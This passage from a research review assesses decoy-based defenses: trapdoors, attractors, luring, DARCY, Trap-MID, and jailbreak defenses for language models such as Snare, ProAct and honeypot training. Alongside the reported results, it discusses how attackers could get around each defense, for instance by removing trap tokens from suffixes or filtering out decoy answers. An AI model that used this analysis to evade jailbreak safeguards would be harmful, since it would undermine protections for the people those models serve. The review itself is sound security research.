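|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Trapdoors | selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
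| Sensitivity Inconsistency | selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Steganalysis | orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

A budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change each pixel value by about 2.5 out of 255, less than a third of the usual 8. At this budget, the orthogonal attack still succeeded every time when the detector's false positive rate was 5%. Even when the detector rejected half of all normal pictures, it stopped at most 7% of the attacks. The trapdoor defense did worse than the other three detectors at this budget.

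Orthogonal steps raised the attack's success rate against trapdoors from 50.5% to 93% at the stricter setting, as one would expect if the quickest way to the target label leads through the trapdoor. But against Dense Layer Analysis, the selective attack did better than the orthogonal one at both budgets wherever their results differed. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack to new defenses without first understanding how it works.

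The paper's text reports a success rate above 99.9% for trapdoors even at a false positive rate of 50%, which contradicts the 92% and 93% in its table. The 50% may be an error for 5%, where the table shows 100%. The lower figures are safer to use, and they hardly change the conclusion.

The designers' own results also may not be directly comparable. Bryniarski and colleagues list an originally reported success rate of 2% at a budget of 0.01, but Shan and colleagues give a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) for their PGD attacks.

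### Which version did the attack defeat?

Bryniarski and colleagues describe random sampling as part of the defense, but they give no sampling rate and don't say whether sampling was on during their attack. They don't mention multiple trapdoors per label. Their description of five sets of 3×3 squares per label could suggest five trapdoors, but in the designers' setup five such squares make up a single trapdoor.

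Judging from the public code, the attack was most likely tested against the basic version of the defense, with one trapdoor per label and possibly no sampling. Shan and colleagues supply a pretrained CIFAR-10 model with the code. Their instructions present sampling as optional and describe no option for several trapdoors per label.

Another clue is the feature vector. If Bryniarski and colleagues used the classifier's ten scores, as they do by default, the detector couldn't have sampled 5% of them, because that is only half a score.

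Even if sampling was on, the attack did not test its main advantage. The designers meant to keep changing the sample of neurons so that the attacker couldn't predict it. But Bryniarski and colleagues gave the attacker direct access to the detector, which, by their description, leaves out the same neurons when it checks an input as when it creates the signature. The attacker could then optimize against exactly the neurons in use.

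The 2021 results are strong evidence against the basic defense but only indirect evidence against the amended one. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded their detector, so the attack did not exploit an error in the conversion. Their confirmation does not show which settings the attackers used.

### Later evaluations

Another attack raises a more basic problem for both repairs. In *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tried to give an adversarial example the features of a normal picture with the target label. They treated the detector as a black box and first submitted ordinary adversarial examples to it. They then altered a picture to move its features toward the average for normal pictures of the target class and away from those of the examples the detector had caught, while keeping the features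 within the normal range for that class.

If such an attack fully succeeds, sampling neurons can't help, because features that look normal on every neuron also look normal on any subset. More trapdoors can't help either, unless the detector also rejects normal pictures of the same class. The attack reaches the target label without resembling the trapdoor, a case the designers' theorems did not rule out. He and colleagues report that it bypassed the defense in extensive tests covering different configurations and variants.

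*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) almost certainly repeats the 2021 results of Bryniarski and colleagues rather than confirming them independently. It lists the trapdoor defense's accuracy under the orthogonal attack as 0% at a false positive rate of 5%, and 7% or 8% at 50%. All eight of its figures for trapdoors, including those for the selective attack, are exactly 100% minus the success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues reported.

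No one appears to have published a later repair of the detector, or any test showing that the amended version withstands an attack built to defeat random sampling. Researchers have continued to use trapdoors for other purposes. *Trap-MID* (2024), for example, plants them to mislead attackers who try to reconstruct private training images from a model.

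## Did other designs with planted decoys hold up better?

Other researchers have planted decoys in image classifiers, text classifiers and face-recognition models. These designs often beat earlier defenses when the attacker lacked a particular piece of knowledge, but did much worse when the attacker had it. The designers ran most of the tests themselves, and Carlini's results on the basic trapdoor give reason to expect that a determined outsider would attack these designs more successfully.

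### Decoys that shape the gradient

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, started from a gap in the theory of trapdoors: a trapdoor can work without the gradient leading to it. They built a counterexample from three networks. C is an ordinary classifier, W reads which trapdoor a picture carries, and D estimates the probability that it carries one at all:

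M(x) = D(x) · W(x) + (1 − D(x)) · C(x)

When a picture carries a trapdoor, D(x) is close to 1 and M outputs the trapdoor's label. On or near a normal picture, D(x) is close to 0, so M has nearly the same outputs and gradients as C. This model meets both aims of trapdoor training, yet a gradient attack behaves as if there were no trapdoor. The example is contrived, and Shan and colleagues' trapdoors did attract the standard attacks, but it shows that their training loss doesn't guarantee that a trapdoor will attract attacks.

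Zhang and colleagues therefore put the condition on the gradient itself. If L is an objective that the attacker tries to raise, a picture x₀ is an attractor when, for every x in some neighborhood of x₀,

cos( ∇L(x), x₀ − x ) ≥ 1 − μ

with a small μ. From anywhere in that neighborhood, the gradient points almost straight at x₀.

The attractors come from digital watermarking, which hides a message in a picture through tiny pixel changes that a decoder can read. A good watermarking scheme can hide any message in any picture, so every picture has watermarked versions nearby. The protected model adds the decoder's outputs W(x) to the classifier's scores C(x) and rescales the sum. For each label, W(x) contains a number measuring how strongly the picture matches a secret message assigned to that label. An attacker who raises the score for "dog" therefore also writes the "dog" message into the picture,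 and one who lowers the score for "cat" suppresses the "cat" message. The detector flags a picture if any match is unusually high or low, or if the matches vary by an unusual amount.

In the main version, with a step size of 3, pixel values of 1.5, 7.5, 13.5 and so on stand for 0, and 4.5, 10.5, 16.5 and so on stand for 1. A pixel value of 100 is 0.5 away from the nearest value for 1 and 2.5 away from the nearest value for 0. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 8 can therefore write any message with this step size, but often can't reproduce the trapdoor's patch within that budget. A second step size of 128 adds broader slopes to mislead attacks that average gradients over many steps.

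On normal MNIST pictures, the classifier's outputs were much larger than the decoder's, but its gradients were much smaller. The classifier therefore determines the label, while the attack follows the decoder's gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.1% to 90.0%.

Zhang and colleagues tested their defense against 18 attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of DeepFool, which searches for the nearest boundary between labels, to 1.9%, compared with 90.8% for LID, 98.5% for feature squeezing and 78.5% for MagNet, another detector. The 1.9% includes only undetected successes, since DeepFool still fooled the classifier on 99.5% of pictures and the detector caught 98.1% of those. The attractors interfered with the search more on MNIST, where DeepFool fooled the classifier on 22.3% of pictures instead of all of them. The highest success rate on CIFAR-10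 was 18.1%, for OptMargin, which looks for adversarial examples that survive small random changes.

In these tests, the attacker didn't use the detector and didn't notice that the model was a sum. An attacker who has the weights and notices this can delete the decoder and attack the classifier alone. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained a version in which the classifier and a simpler decoder share every layer but the last, and then merged their last layers. This version is harder to take apart but protects less well. DeepFool succeeded against it on 38.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

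An attacker who knows about the attractors but not the secret messages can smooth out small bumps by averaging the gradient over earlier steps and over random points near the picture. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, PGD with both kinds of averaging succeeded on 24.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures against the plain sum and 46.2% against the merged version. Ordinary PGD had succeeded on 0.1% against the plain sum.

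An attacker can also avoid the attractors by training a substitute model on similar pictures. PGD examples from such a substitute fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier 62.9% of the time and the merged version 59.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then added an adversarially trained classifier and rejected pictures on which the two models disagreed, which cut the rate to 13.2%. Most of that protection must come from the added classifier, since the attractors alone had lowered the rate by only 3.9 percentage points. No test included an attacker who put the secret messages into a joint loss, the kind of attack that had already weakened the basic trapdoor detector.

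### A decoy in front of a hidden model

*Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2020) describes a defense that hides the protected model, M, behind a second network, P, which alters each picture before M classifies it. Attackers can query only the combination, T(x) = M(P(x)), so they build adversarial examples for T. The defense works if these examples fail on M alone.

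The designers train P so that T gives the same labels as M but has different weaknesses. Suppose M gives a picture its highest score for "cat" and its second highest for "dog". The loss for this picture is then

luring loss = −λ · (s_cat − s_dog) + max(0, s_rival − s_cat)

where all the scores are T's and s_rival is the score of T's own runner-up. The first term pushes "dog" as far below "cat" as possible, and the second keeps "cat" on top. The label that is easiest to reach in M thus becomes hard to reach in T. An attack on T should end up at some other label, having changed pixels that matter less to M. Training P requires M's outputs but no labeled pictures.

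The defender can run both models and reject any picture they disagree on. Alternatively, the defender can put T in consumer devices and keep M for a secured system. Attacks developed on the devices should then fail against M.

Bernhard and colleagues attacked T with four gradient attacks designed to transfer between models, although in their threat model the attacker sees only T's scores. The table shows results for the most successful attack. In the control, they trained P only to reproduce M's outputs.

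| Dataset and budget | Control: M still correct | Control: M correct or attack detected | Luring: M still correct | Luring: M correct or attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 0.03 | 41% | 45% | 81% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 15% | 19% | 30% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 23% | 35% | 40% | 55% |

Luring beat the control everywhere, but on CIFAR-10 most attacks still worked. A second control, with both networks retrained together in the usual way, reached 24% and 28% on that dataset, so the luring loss itself added fairly little.

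Rejecting pictures on which the models disagree is also expensive. On normal CIFAR-10 pictures, M is correct 89.3% of the time, T 85.3%, and both 82.2%. Exactly one of them is therefore correct on

(89.3 − 82.2) + (85.3 − 82.2) = 10.2%

of normal pictures. The models must disagree on all of these, so the false positive rate is at least 10.2%. The same calculation gives at least 13.8% on ImageNet.

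Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with T's weights could extract M and defeat the defense. Attackers must also be unable to query M, because some attacks need only a model's labels. This is a problem for the version that runs both models, which accepts a picture only when M and T give it the same label. If users can tell when the system rejects a picture, every accepted picture reveals M's label. Bernhard and colleagues did not test an attacker who exploits this. They also argue, without testing it, that knowing about the luring loss would not help an attacker because reversing its effect would take too much work.

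An attacker could also ignore T and train a substitute for M on similar pictures. M is an ordinary classifier, and luring doesn't protect it against this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, such attacks worked on an undefended classifier more than half the time.

Bernhard and colleagues also tried a trapdoored model in place of T, using Shan and colleagues' code. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, M classified 58% of the attacked pictures correctly. For 77% of them, either M was correct or the defender detected the attack, about twice as many as with luring. Luring did better on SVHN. Bernhard and colleagues also observed that adversarial examples transferred well from M to its trapdoored version, though they give no figure. Shan and colleagues had found almost no transfer in that direction. Bernhard and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which usually transfer more easily, but their observation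 suggests that the low transfer rates do not hold for all attacks.

### Trapdoor words in text classifiers

UniTrigger, an attack on text classifiers, searches for a few words that can be added to almost any text to make the classifier give it a chosen label. In one experiment, adding two words reduced a movie-review classifier's accuracy to below 2%. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) plant trapdoors to defend against this attack.

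Trapdoors suit UniTrigger better than they suit PGD, because UniTrigger can pick exactly the words that the owner planted.

The owner chooses one or more trapdoor words for each label, adds them to training texts with other labels, and trains the classifier to give those texts the protected label. DARCY looks for words that move a text's features away from those of the other labels, and it keeps words for different labels far apart in meaning. A second network learns to recognize the features of texts with trapdoor words, replacing Shan and colleagues' signatures and thresholds.

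Against attackers who didn't know about the trapdoors, DARCY had an AUC of about 0.99 in most cases and an average false positive rate below 1%. Le and colleagues then had the attacker skip the 20 most promising words at each step of the search, since those were likely to be trapdoors. These are the detection rates for classifiers based on the language model BERT, with false positive rates between 0.1% and 6.2%:

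| Dataset | One trapdoor word per label | Five trapdoor words per label | No trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 50.7% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| Subjectivity | 41.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| SST (sentiment) | 1.6% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| AG News (topics) | 40.7% | 94.0% | 84.0% |

In the last column, the owner plants nothing, runs UniTrigger on the classifier several times, and trains a detector on the phrases it finds. With BERT, this method beat five trapdoor words on one dataset and came fairly close on the others, so an owner who expects UniTrigger can get much of the benefit without planting anything. With a smaller recurrent network, five trapdoor words did better on all four datasets.

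The next attacker knew about the trapdoors but didn't have the detector. The attacker ran UniTrigger ten times, treated the results as likely trapdoors, trained a copy of the detector on them, and searched for phrases that the copy would accept. The real detector caught almost none of the resulting attacks when each label had one trapdoor word, but over 98% when each had ten or more. Le and colleagues explain that UniTrigger keeps finding the same few trapdoor words even from random starting points, so the attacker's copy doesn't learn the rest. When the attacker also skipped promising words, the defense needed 15 to 30 trapdoor words per label to keep detection high.

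Extra trapdoors had helped little in image classifiers, possibly because an attack on an image can end up at a blend of several trapdoors, while an attack on text has to use actual words.

Detection fell sharply when the attacker had the detector and could include it in the search. This happened no matter how many trapdoor words the owner had planted, although five words made the drop smaller for one type of network. Le and colleagues conclude that access to the detector is the key to attacking honeypot defenses.

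*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an attack can succeed by imitating normal texts. The attack searches for trigger words that, at the layer DARCY inspects, give a text the same distribution of features as normal texts of a randomly chosen category. The paper reports that these triggers evade DARCY and cause the largest possible loss of accuracy in the models it protects. He and colleagues used the same strategy against image trapdoors in 2021, and extra trapdoors help no more against it in text than in images.

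### Trapdoors that protect training data

In model inversion, the attacker tries to learn what a model's private training pictures look like. Against a face-recognition model, the attacker typically trains an image generator on public photographs and searches for generated faces that the model confidently labels as a particular person. *Trap-MID* plants a trapdoor for each person, so that the search produces a face that carries the person's trigger but doesn't resemble them. The defense doesn't need to detect the attack, because the attack fails if it produces the wrong face. The attacker may have the model's architecture and all its weights.

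The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. The owner blends 2% of the pattern with 98% of the picture, so no pixel value changes by more than about 5 out of 255. During training, a second network classifies pictures as normal or containing the trigger, and the owner adjusts the patterns to fool it. The owner also crops, rotates and flips the training pictures at random so that the trigger still works after such changes.

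The designers prove a theorem about when this should work. Let δ measure how much better the model predicts a person from triggered pictures than from that person's real pictures, and let ε measure how far the triggered pictures depart from normal ones. For a given person, the model then assigns triggered pictures a higher log-likelihood than real ones, by at least δ − ε on average. A strong, natural-looking trigger is therefore an attractive target for the attacker, although the designers note that this does not guarantee an attack will find it.

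They tested Trap-MID on a model trained to recognize 1,000 celebrities. A separate classifier judged whether each reconstructed face looked like the right person. The table shows how often it did, with the lowest rate among three earlier defenses for comparison:

| Attack | No defense | Best earlier defense | Trap-MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 14.3% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| KED-MI | 56.5% | 32.5% | 9.2% |
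| PLG-MI | 95.8% | 89.2% | 6.2% |
| LOMMA with GMI | 67.6% | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| LOMMA with KED-MI | 79.5% | 63.6% | 61.3% |
| PLG-MI, adapted to trapdoors | 98.8% | 87.6% | 74.3% |

The result for PLG-MI stands out because earlier defenses barely affected that attack, but it depends on the trigger's design. With Shan and colleagues' patches of five squares, PLG-MI still succeeded 93.1% of the time. With Trap-MID's own patterns, it succeeded 93.9% of the time when they were blended in at 5%, but only 1.9% at 3%. Trap-MID's designers explain that PLG-MI penalizes unnatural-looking faces and so avoids visible triggers.

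LOMMA gets around much of the protection by training new models to imitate the protected one on ordinary pictures, then using these copies to guide its search. The copies aren't trained on the protected model's responses to the triggers, so they don't fully learn the trapdoors. Substitute models in Shan and colleagues' tests did learn the trapdoor and led attackers into it, but an owner can't count on every copy to do so. Combining Trap-MID with one of the earlier defenses, which trains the model to be overconfident, lowered LOMMA's success rates to 22.8% and 42.5%.

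An attacker using the adapted version of PLG-MI needs to know only that trapdoors exist. The attack moves the features of each generated face toward the average features of public photographs that the model labels as the same person. This raised the attack's success rate from 6.2% to 74.3%. The rate was no higher (70.4%) when the attacker also had the trapdoor signatures. Like the attacks by Peng and colleagues and by He and colleagues, this one works by imitating normal inputs.

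The adapted attack needs public photographs similar to the private ones. In the main tests, both sets came from the same collection. When the attacker used a different collection of faces, the adapted attack succeeded 21.9% of the time without the signatures and 31.0% with them, compared with 89.4% against an undefended model. The signatures seem to help the attack more when the attacker's photographs are a worse match.

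The protection also varies from one training run to the next because the patterns start out random. KED-MI's success rate averaged 9.2% over five runs but reached 23.8% in the worst one. The defense also lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 86.2% to 81.4% and increased training time from 15 minutes to 75. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) evaluates defenses including Trap-MID and a 2025 method that trains on partly erased pictures instead of planting decoys.

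Trap-MID uses faint, spread-out triggers, which seemed better suited to gradient attacks than Shan and colleagues' patches. Its designers tested it against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, using Shan and colleagues' detection method. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught just over 78% of the adversarial examples. Shan and colleagues had caught at least 94% on YouTube Face, with weaker attacks and a different model. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that spreading out the trigger makes adversarial examples easier to detect.

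### What the attacker must not have

The designs differ in what they need to keep from the attacker and in how badly they fail without it:

| Design | What the attacker must lack | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors | a way to separate the decoder from the classifier, and a good substitute model | separating them leaves an undefended classifier, and 59.0% of PGD examples from a substitute work |
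| Luring | the weights of T and any access to M | the attacker can attack M directly |
| DARCY | the detector, or a way to imitate normal features | detection drops sharply |
| Trap-MID | a reason to suspect trapdoors, or public pictures similar to the private ones | 74.3% of reconstructions succeed |

Luring requires the most secrecy, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can plausibly provide it. With DARCY, the attacker can have the classifier, and only the detector must stay secret. This is easier than hiding the whole model, but an attack that makes texts look normal may not need the detector. Trap-MID withstands several strong attacks even when the attacker has the entire model. Its remaining assumptions are harder to enforce, because its method is public and an owner can't stop attackers from collecting photographs of faces. Attractors and luring have the same problem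 whenever the attacker can find enough similar pictures to train a substitute model.

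## Can planted traps catch attacks on language models?

The designs described so far protect classifiers. A chat model writes free text instead of choosing a label, and its developers train it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, but automated searches find many others, and every automated search needs a measure of progress. Defenders have tried to corrupt two such measures: the loss that guides a search for tokens, and the output of a second model that checks whether an answer is harmful.

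In a suffix attack, the attacker adds a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful question. The string doesn't have to make sense. If Q is the question, S the suffix and A the opening of an answer that complies, the attacker looks for a suffix with a low value of

L(Q + S, A) = −log( probability that the model answers Q + S with A )

This corresponds to the loss on the target label in an image attack. But tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't change one slightly. GCG, a widely used suffix attack, uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most, tries some of them and keeps the best. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, so nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance.

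### Snare: trap tokens in the suffix

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest descendant of the trapdoor, a system later renamed Snare. The model's owner chooses 100 trap tokens and fine-tunes the model so that suffix searches drift toward them. The attacker should then either get stuck at a suffix that doesn't work or find one that works but contains a trap token, which the owner can recognize.

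Trap tokens have to be rare in normal text. Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B have separate tokens for the same word with and without a space in front. The version without the space seldom occurs in ordinary writing, so Du and colleagues used those tokens as traps. Vicuna-13B's tokenizer works differently, so for that model they picked rare tokens from the vocabulary.

For training, they draw a random suffix S and make a trap version S′ by replacing some of its tokens with trap tokens. Write ℓ(S) for the attacker's loss on a suffix and n(S) for the model's loss on a harmless answer that isn't a refusal. G(v) is the gradient's estimate of how the attacker's loss would change if token v went into the suffix, so a low value makes v attractive to the attacker. The training loss has four terms for the trap, plus one that preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests:

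| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | max(0, ℓ(S′) − ℓ(S) + 0.42) | trap suffixes look better to the attacker than random ones |
| Safety | 2 − ℓ(S′) | trap suffixes don't produce the harmful answer |
| Gradient | max(0, G(trap token) − lowest G(other token) + 0.19) | a trap token comes first on the attacker's list of replacements |
| Stopping | max(0, n(S′) − ℓ(S′) + 0.95) | a harmless answer is more likely than the harmful one |

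The gradient term makes the gradient itself point to the trap, as the attractors of Zhang, Chang and Lee do. Shan and colleagues' trapdoor training lacked this.

The ordering and safety terms pull in opposite directions, and their sum has a surprising effect. As long as the ordering term is above zero, the two add up to

( ℓ(S′) − ℓ(S) + 0.42 ) + ( 2 − ℓ(S′) ) = 2.42 − ℓ(S)

The loss on the trap suffix cancels out, so training can reduce the sum only by raising the attacker's loss on random suffixes. Once the loss on the trap suffix is more than 0.42 below the loss on the random one, the ordering term is zero and the safety term raises the trap suffix's loss again. Together, the terms raise the attacker's loss everywhere but keep it slightly lower on the traps. This is ordinary hardening with a trap added, and it may explain much of what follows.

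### How Snare recognizes a suffix

The traceability score of a prompt P is the share of its tokens that are trap tokens:

Φ(P) = (number of trap tokens in P) / (number of tokens in P)

Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for ordinary instructions, which was zero, so a single trap token is enough to count as a trace. For example, a 50-token prompt with one trap token scores 0.02, which is above the threshold.

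On three collections of harmless text, this rule flagged at most 0.38% of inputs for Qwen and LLaMA, but 3.3% to 6.4% for Vicuna, where the detector compares strings instead of tokens. At least 30% of random token sequences also scored above zero for Vicuna. Some traces on Vicuna could therefore be coincidences unrelated to the direction of the search.

The threshold can't go much higher, because the share of successful jailbreaks that leave a trace falls from 88% to 77% at 0.01 and to 4% at 0.03. Nearly all traced prompts therefore contain few trap tokens, at most three in a prompt of 100 tokens.

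### Results against attackers who ignore the traps

Du and colleagues tried five suffix attacks on each of the three models, with 100 harmful questions each. An AI judge decided whether each answer was harmful. GCG and its faster variant Probe use gradients, AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, JSAA makes random changes, and Transfer looks for suffixes that also work on other models. For each model, the table shows the attack's success rate without a defense, then the rate of attacks that both succeeded and went untraced with Snare.

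| Attack | Qwen | LLaMA | Vicuna | Jailbreaks with Snare, all models | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 71% → 5% | 9 of 300 | 4 |
| Probe | 21% → 0% | 6% → 1% | 64% → 3% | 5 of 300 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 0% | 29% → 0% | 49% → 1% | 4 of 300 | 3 |
| JSAA | 94% → 5% | 85% → 0% | 77% → 0% | 15 of 300 | 10 |
| Transfer | 89% → 0% | 38% → 0% | 81% → 0% | 91 of 300 | 91 |

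Overall, 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%) produced a harmful answer, compared with 53% without a defense. Fifteen of those 124 left no trace, or 1% of all attempts. The paper's abstract gives a success rate below 0.01%, apparently because the fraction 0.01 was written as a percentage without being converted.

The 88% tracing rate is high largely because of Transfer, which accounts for 91 of the 109 traced jailbreaks. Snare traced 18 of the 33 jailbreaks (55%) from the other four attacks.

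The comparison with other defenses favors Snare because it counts a traced jailbreak as a successful defense, even though the attacker has the harmful answer. When every harmful answer is counted, Snare lets through 8.3%, more than several defenses that use a second language model as a guard, some of which let through 1% or less. However, Snare uses fewer computing resources. Its check takes a fraction of a millisecond and needs about 16 megabytes of extra memory, while the most effective guard models need more than 13 gigabytes.

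Training and testing used the same 100 questions, so Du and colleagues also ran JSAA against LLaMA on 520 questions from another collection, where the success rate fell from 97% to 0.2%. Training the model to refuse the harmful questions in the ordinary way was much less effective. In that comparison, attacks succeeded 62% of the time on Qwen, 14% on LLaMA and 20% on Vicuna, compared with 0%, 0% and 1% with Snare.

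### An attacker who avoids the trap tokens

In the standard tests, the attacker doesn't know the trap tokens, or doesn't care about leaving them in the suffix. Du and colleagues also tested attackers who know the tokens and ban them, penalize them in the search objective, or search for longer. They ran all of these tests with GCG on Qwen.

When attackers banned all 100 trap tokens, the strictest form of penalty, GCG failed on all 25 questions. Without a defense it would have succeeded on about seven, so Snare clearly still helped. However, zero successes out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. In a separate test, an attacker who knew all the trap tokens ran GCG for 4,000 steps instead of the usual 500. The average loss kept falling, from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 0.95 after 4,000, but no attack succeeded.

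Du and colleagues attribute these results to a rugged loss landscape full of misleading local minima. But the defense also works when the attacker never uses a trap token, so the tokens themselves don't explain its success. Even without a ban, only 20% of GCG's final suffixes on Qwen contained one. Removing the gradient term from training reduced this to 5%, and no attack succeeded. The fine-tuning appears to make the model harder to attack in general, as the sum of the ordering and safety terms would suggest, and the traps mainly add a chance of detecting attacks that get through.

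GCG was also a weak attack on Qwen. It succeeded 28% of the time on the undefended model, compared with 94% for JSAA and 89% for Transfer. Transfer would have been the most informative attack to repeat with the trap tokens banned, but Du and colleagues report no such test. Transfer produced 91 jailbreaks against Snare, all traced, and the ban would show whether it could find equally good suffixes without those tokens.

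An attacker may not need to search again. Most traced prompts contain very few trap tokens, so the attacker could replace those tokens one at a time and check whether the jailbreak still works. The trap tokens may not be hard to identify either. If the gradient term works as intended, the same unusual tokens will top the list of replacements for many different questions. As with Carlini's estimate of the trapdoor signature from ordinary attacks, a stronger lure would reveal more about the trap. Nobody has tried either step on Snare.

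The value of a trace also depends on who runs the model. A company that answers requests on its own servers can check a prompt before answering, refuse it, or investigate the account behind it. When someone runs the model privately, nobody sees the trace. For the three models tested, that person could also use the public version without Snare.

### ProAct: decoy answers that end the search

Snare's stopping term exploits another weakness, which is that AutoDAN stops searching once the model's answer contains no refusal. Against Snare, all the successes AutoDAN reported on Qwen and LLaMA were false, as were 96% of those on Vicuna. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) base a whole defense, ProAct, on such false successes.

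ProAct targets attacks that need only the model's answers. In these attacks, one language model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and another model judges whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker revises the prompt and tries again, so a refusal is useful feedback. In a sample of successful attacks on a model with an input filter, only 12% worked on the first attempt, and the rest took two to five.

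ProAct replaces the refusal with a decoy in three steps:

1. A language model checks whether the target has refused a request for safety reasons. If it hasn't, the user gets the target's answer unchanged.
2. After a refusal, a second model receives a summary of the topic in a few words and writes an answer that looks harmful but contains nothing useful. It might claim, for example, that a meaningless string of symbols is an encoded set of instructions.
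3. A third model judges the decoy as an attacker's judge might. If it isn't convinced, its reasons go back to the writer, which tries again.

Let J(r) be 1 if the attacker's judge considers the answer r a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and let H(r) be 1 if r really is harmful. The defender wants answers for which

J(r) · (1 − H(r)) = 1

meaning that the judge accepts them although they are harmless. An attacker who trusts the judge then stops and goes away with the decoy.

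Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks on six models with four sets of harmful requests. PAIR, TAP and DAGR revise single prompts, while X-Teaming plans whole conversations. The success rates below are averages over all models and sets of requests. The last column, based on one of the four sets, shows the share of successful defenses that were due to a decoy rather than the target's own resistance.

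| Attack | Success without ProAct | Success with ProAct | Defenses due to a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 0.6% | 78% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% | 86% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% | 44% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% | 87% |

The decoys clearly work on these attackers. X-Teaming still succeeds often, presumably because ProAct acts only after the target refuses, and a conversation that starts innocently may reach the harmful answer without a refusal. Adding a filter that checks the target's answers helped a great deal against X-Teaming. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded 8% to 26% of the time against the filter alone and at most 2% against the filter with ProAct.

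Zhao and colleagues take the success rates from the attack programs' own reports, but those programs would count a convincing decoy as a success. They don't explain how they separate decoys from real jailbreaks.

ProAct assumes that the attacker believes the judge and stops at the first apparent success. Even a capable judge can be fooled. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rate 100 decoys for compliance on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.52. But GPT-5 wasn't warned that decoys existed, and the paper doesn't test an attack by someone who knows about them.

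Such an attacker could keep searching after an apparent success and sort the answers later. Many of the decoys appear to contain encoded text, so a program could try to decode it and discard the answer if the result is gibberish. Recognizing a decoy reveals that the target refused, because ProAct sends decoys only after a refusal. ProAct would therefore add no protection against an attacker who could recognize every decoy.

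The defense could also mislead users who ask harmless questions. If the model mistook such a question for a harmful one, it would give convincing nonsense instead of an honest refusal. Scores on an instruction-following test stayed exactly the same, but such a test could hardly detect this problem because it contains few requests that a model would refuse.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the decoy to whole conversations. Four cooperating AI agents give suspected attackers vague and misleading answers to waste their time and computing power.

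### Training a model to fail uselessly

A defender can also put the decoy into the model's weights. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to make the resulting answers useless. Their honeypots are cooperative-sounding answers that stay on the topic of a harmful request but don't help anyone carry it out. For instance, a honeypot about malware tells the reader to tap the Ctrl key three times.

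Four common automated judges could barely distinguish honeypots from real harmful answers. Together they flagged 91% of the honeypots and 93% of the harmful answers. A stronger judge, told to look for usable detail and watch out for honeypots, rated 36% of the honeypots and 78% of the harmful answers as usable. This suggests that ProAct's decoys could lose much of their effect once an attacker tells the judge what to look for. Human experts found the honeypots much less useful on average, scoring them 1.5 out of 4 compared with 3.4 for the harmful answers, but not all of the honeypots are harmless.

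Unlike ProAct, this defense doesn't aim to produce decoys. Training makes both kinds of answer unlikely, so that the model should still refuse, and adds a preference for the case in which it fails. If s(y) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer y, the preference loss is

−log σ( β · ( s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. By default, β is 2 and the margin m is 0.5. If the honeypot has an average log-probability of −5 and the harmful answer −5.2, the loss is about 1.04. If the harmful answer falls to −7, the loss drops to 0.05.

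Standard preference training would compare these scores with the original model's. Simko and colleagues omit that comparison because the original model usually assigns a much lower probability to a honeypot's odd text than to a harmful answer. With the comparison, training could reduce the loss by narrowing this gap without ever making the honeypot more likely than the harmful answer.

Researchers added honeypots to two existing defenses. The threshold defense penalizes the model whenever an unwanted answer becomes too likely, and circuit breaking disrupts the internal activations that accompany harmful answers. Accuracy on ordinary tests hardly changed.

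### When the attacker checks for usable answers

The main attacker is another language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write better jailbreaks for a given target. Its reward comes from StrongREJECT, one of the judges that honeypots fool. It can reuse its earlier successes and choose the first 50 characters of the target's answer. This makes it a strong adaptive attacker in most respects, but StrongREJECT often rewards it for getting useless answers.

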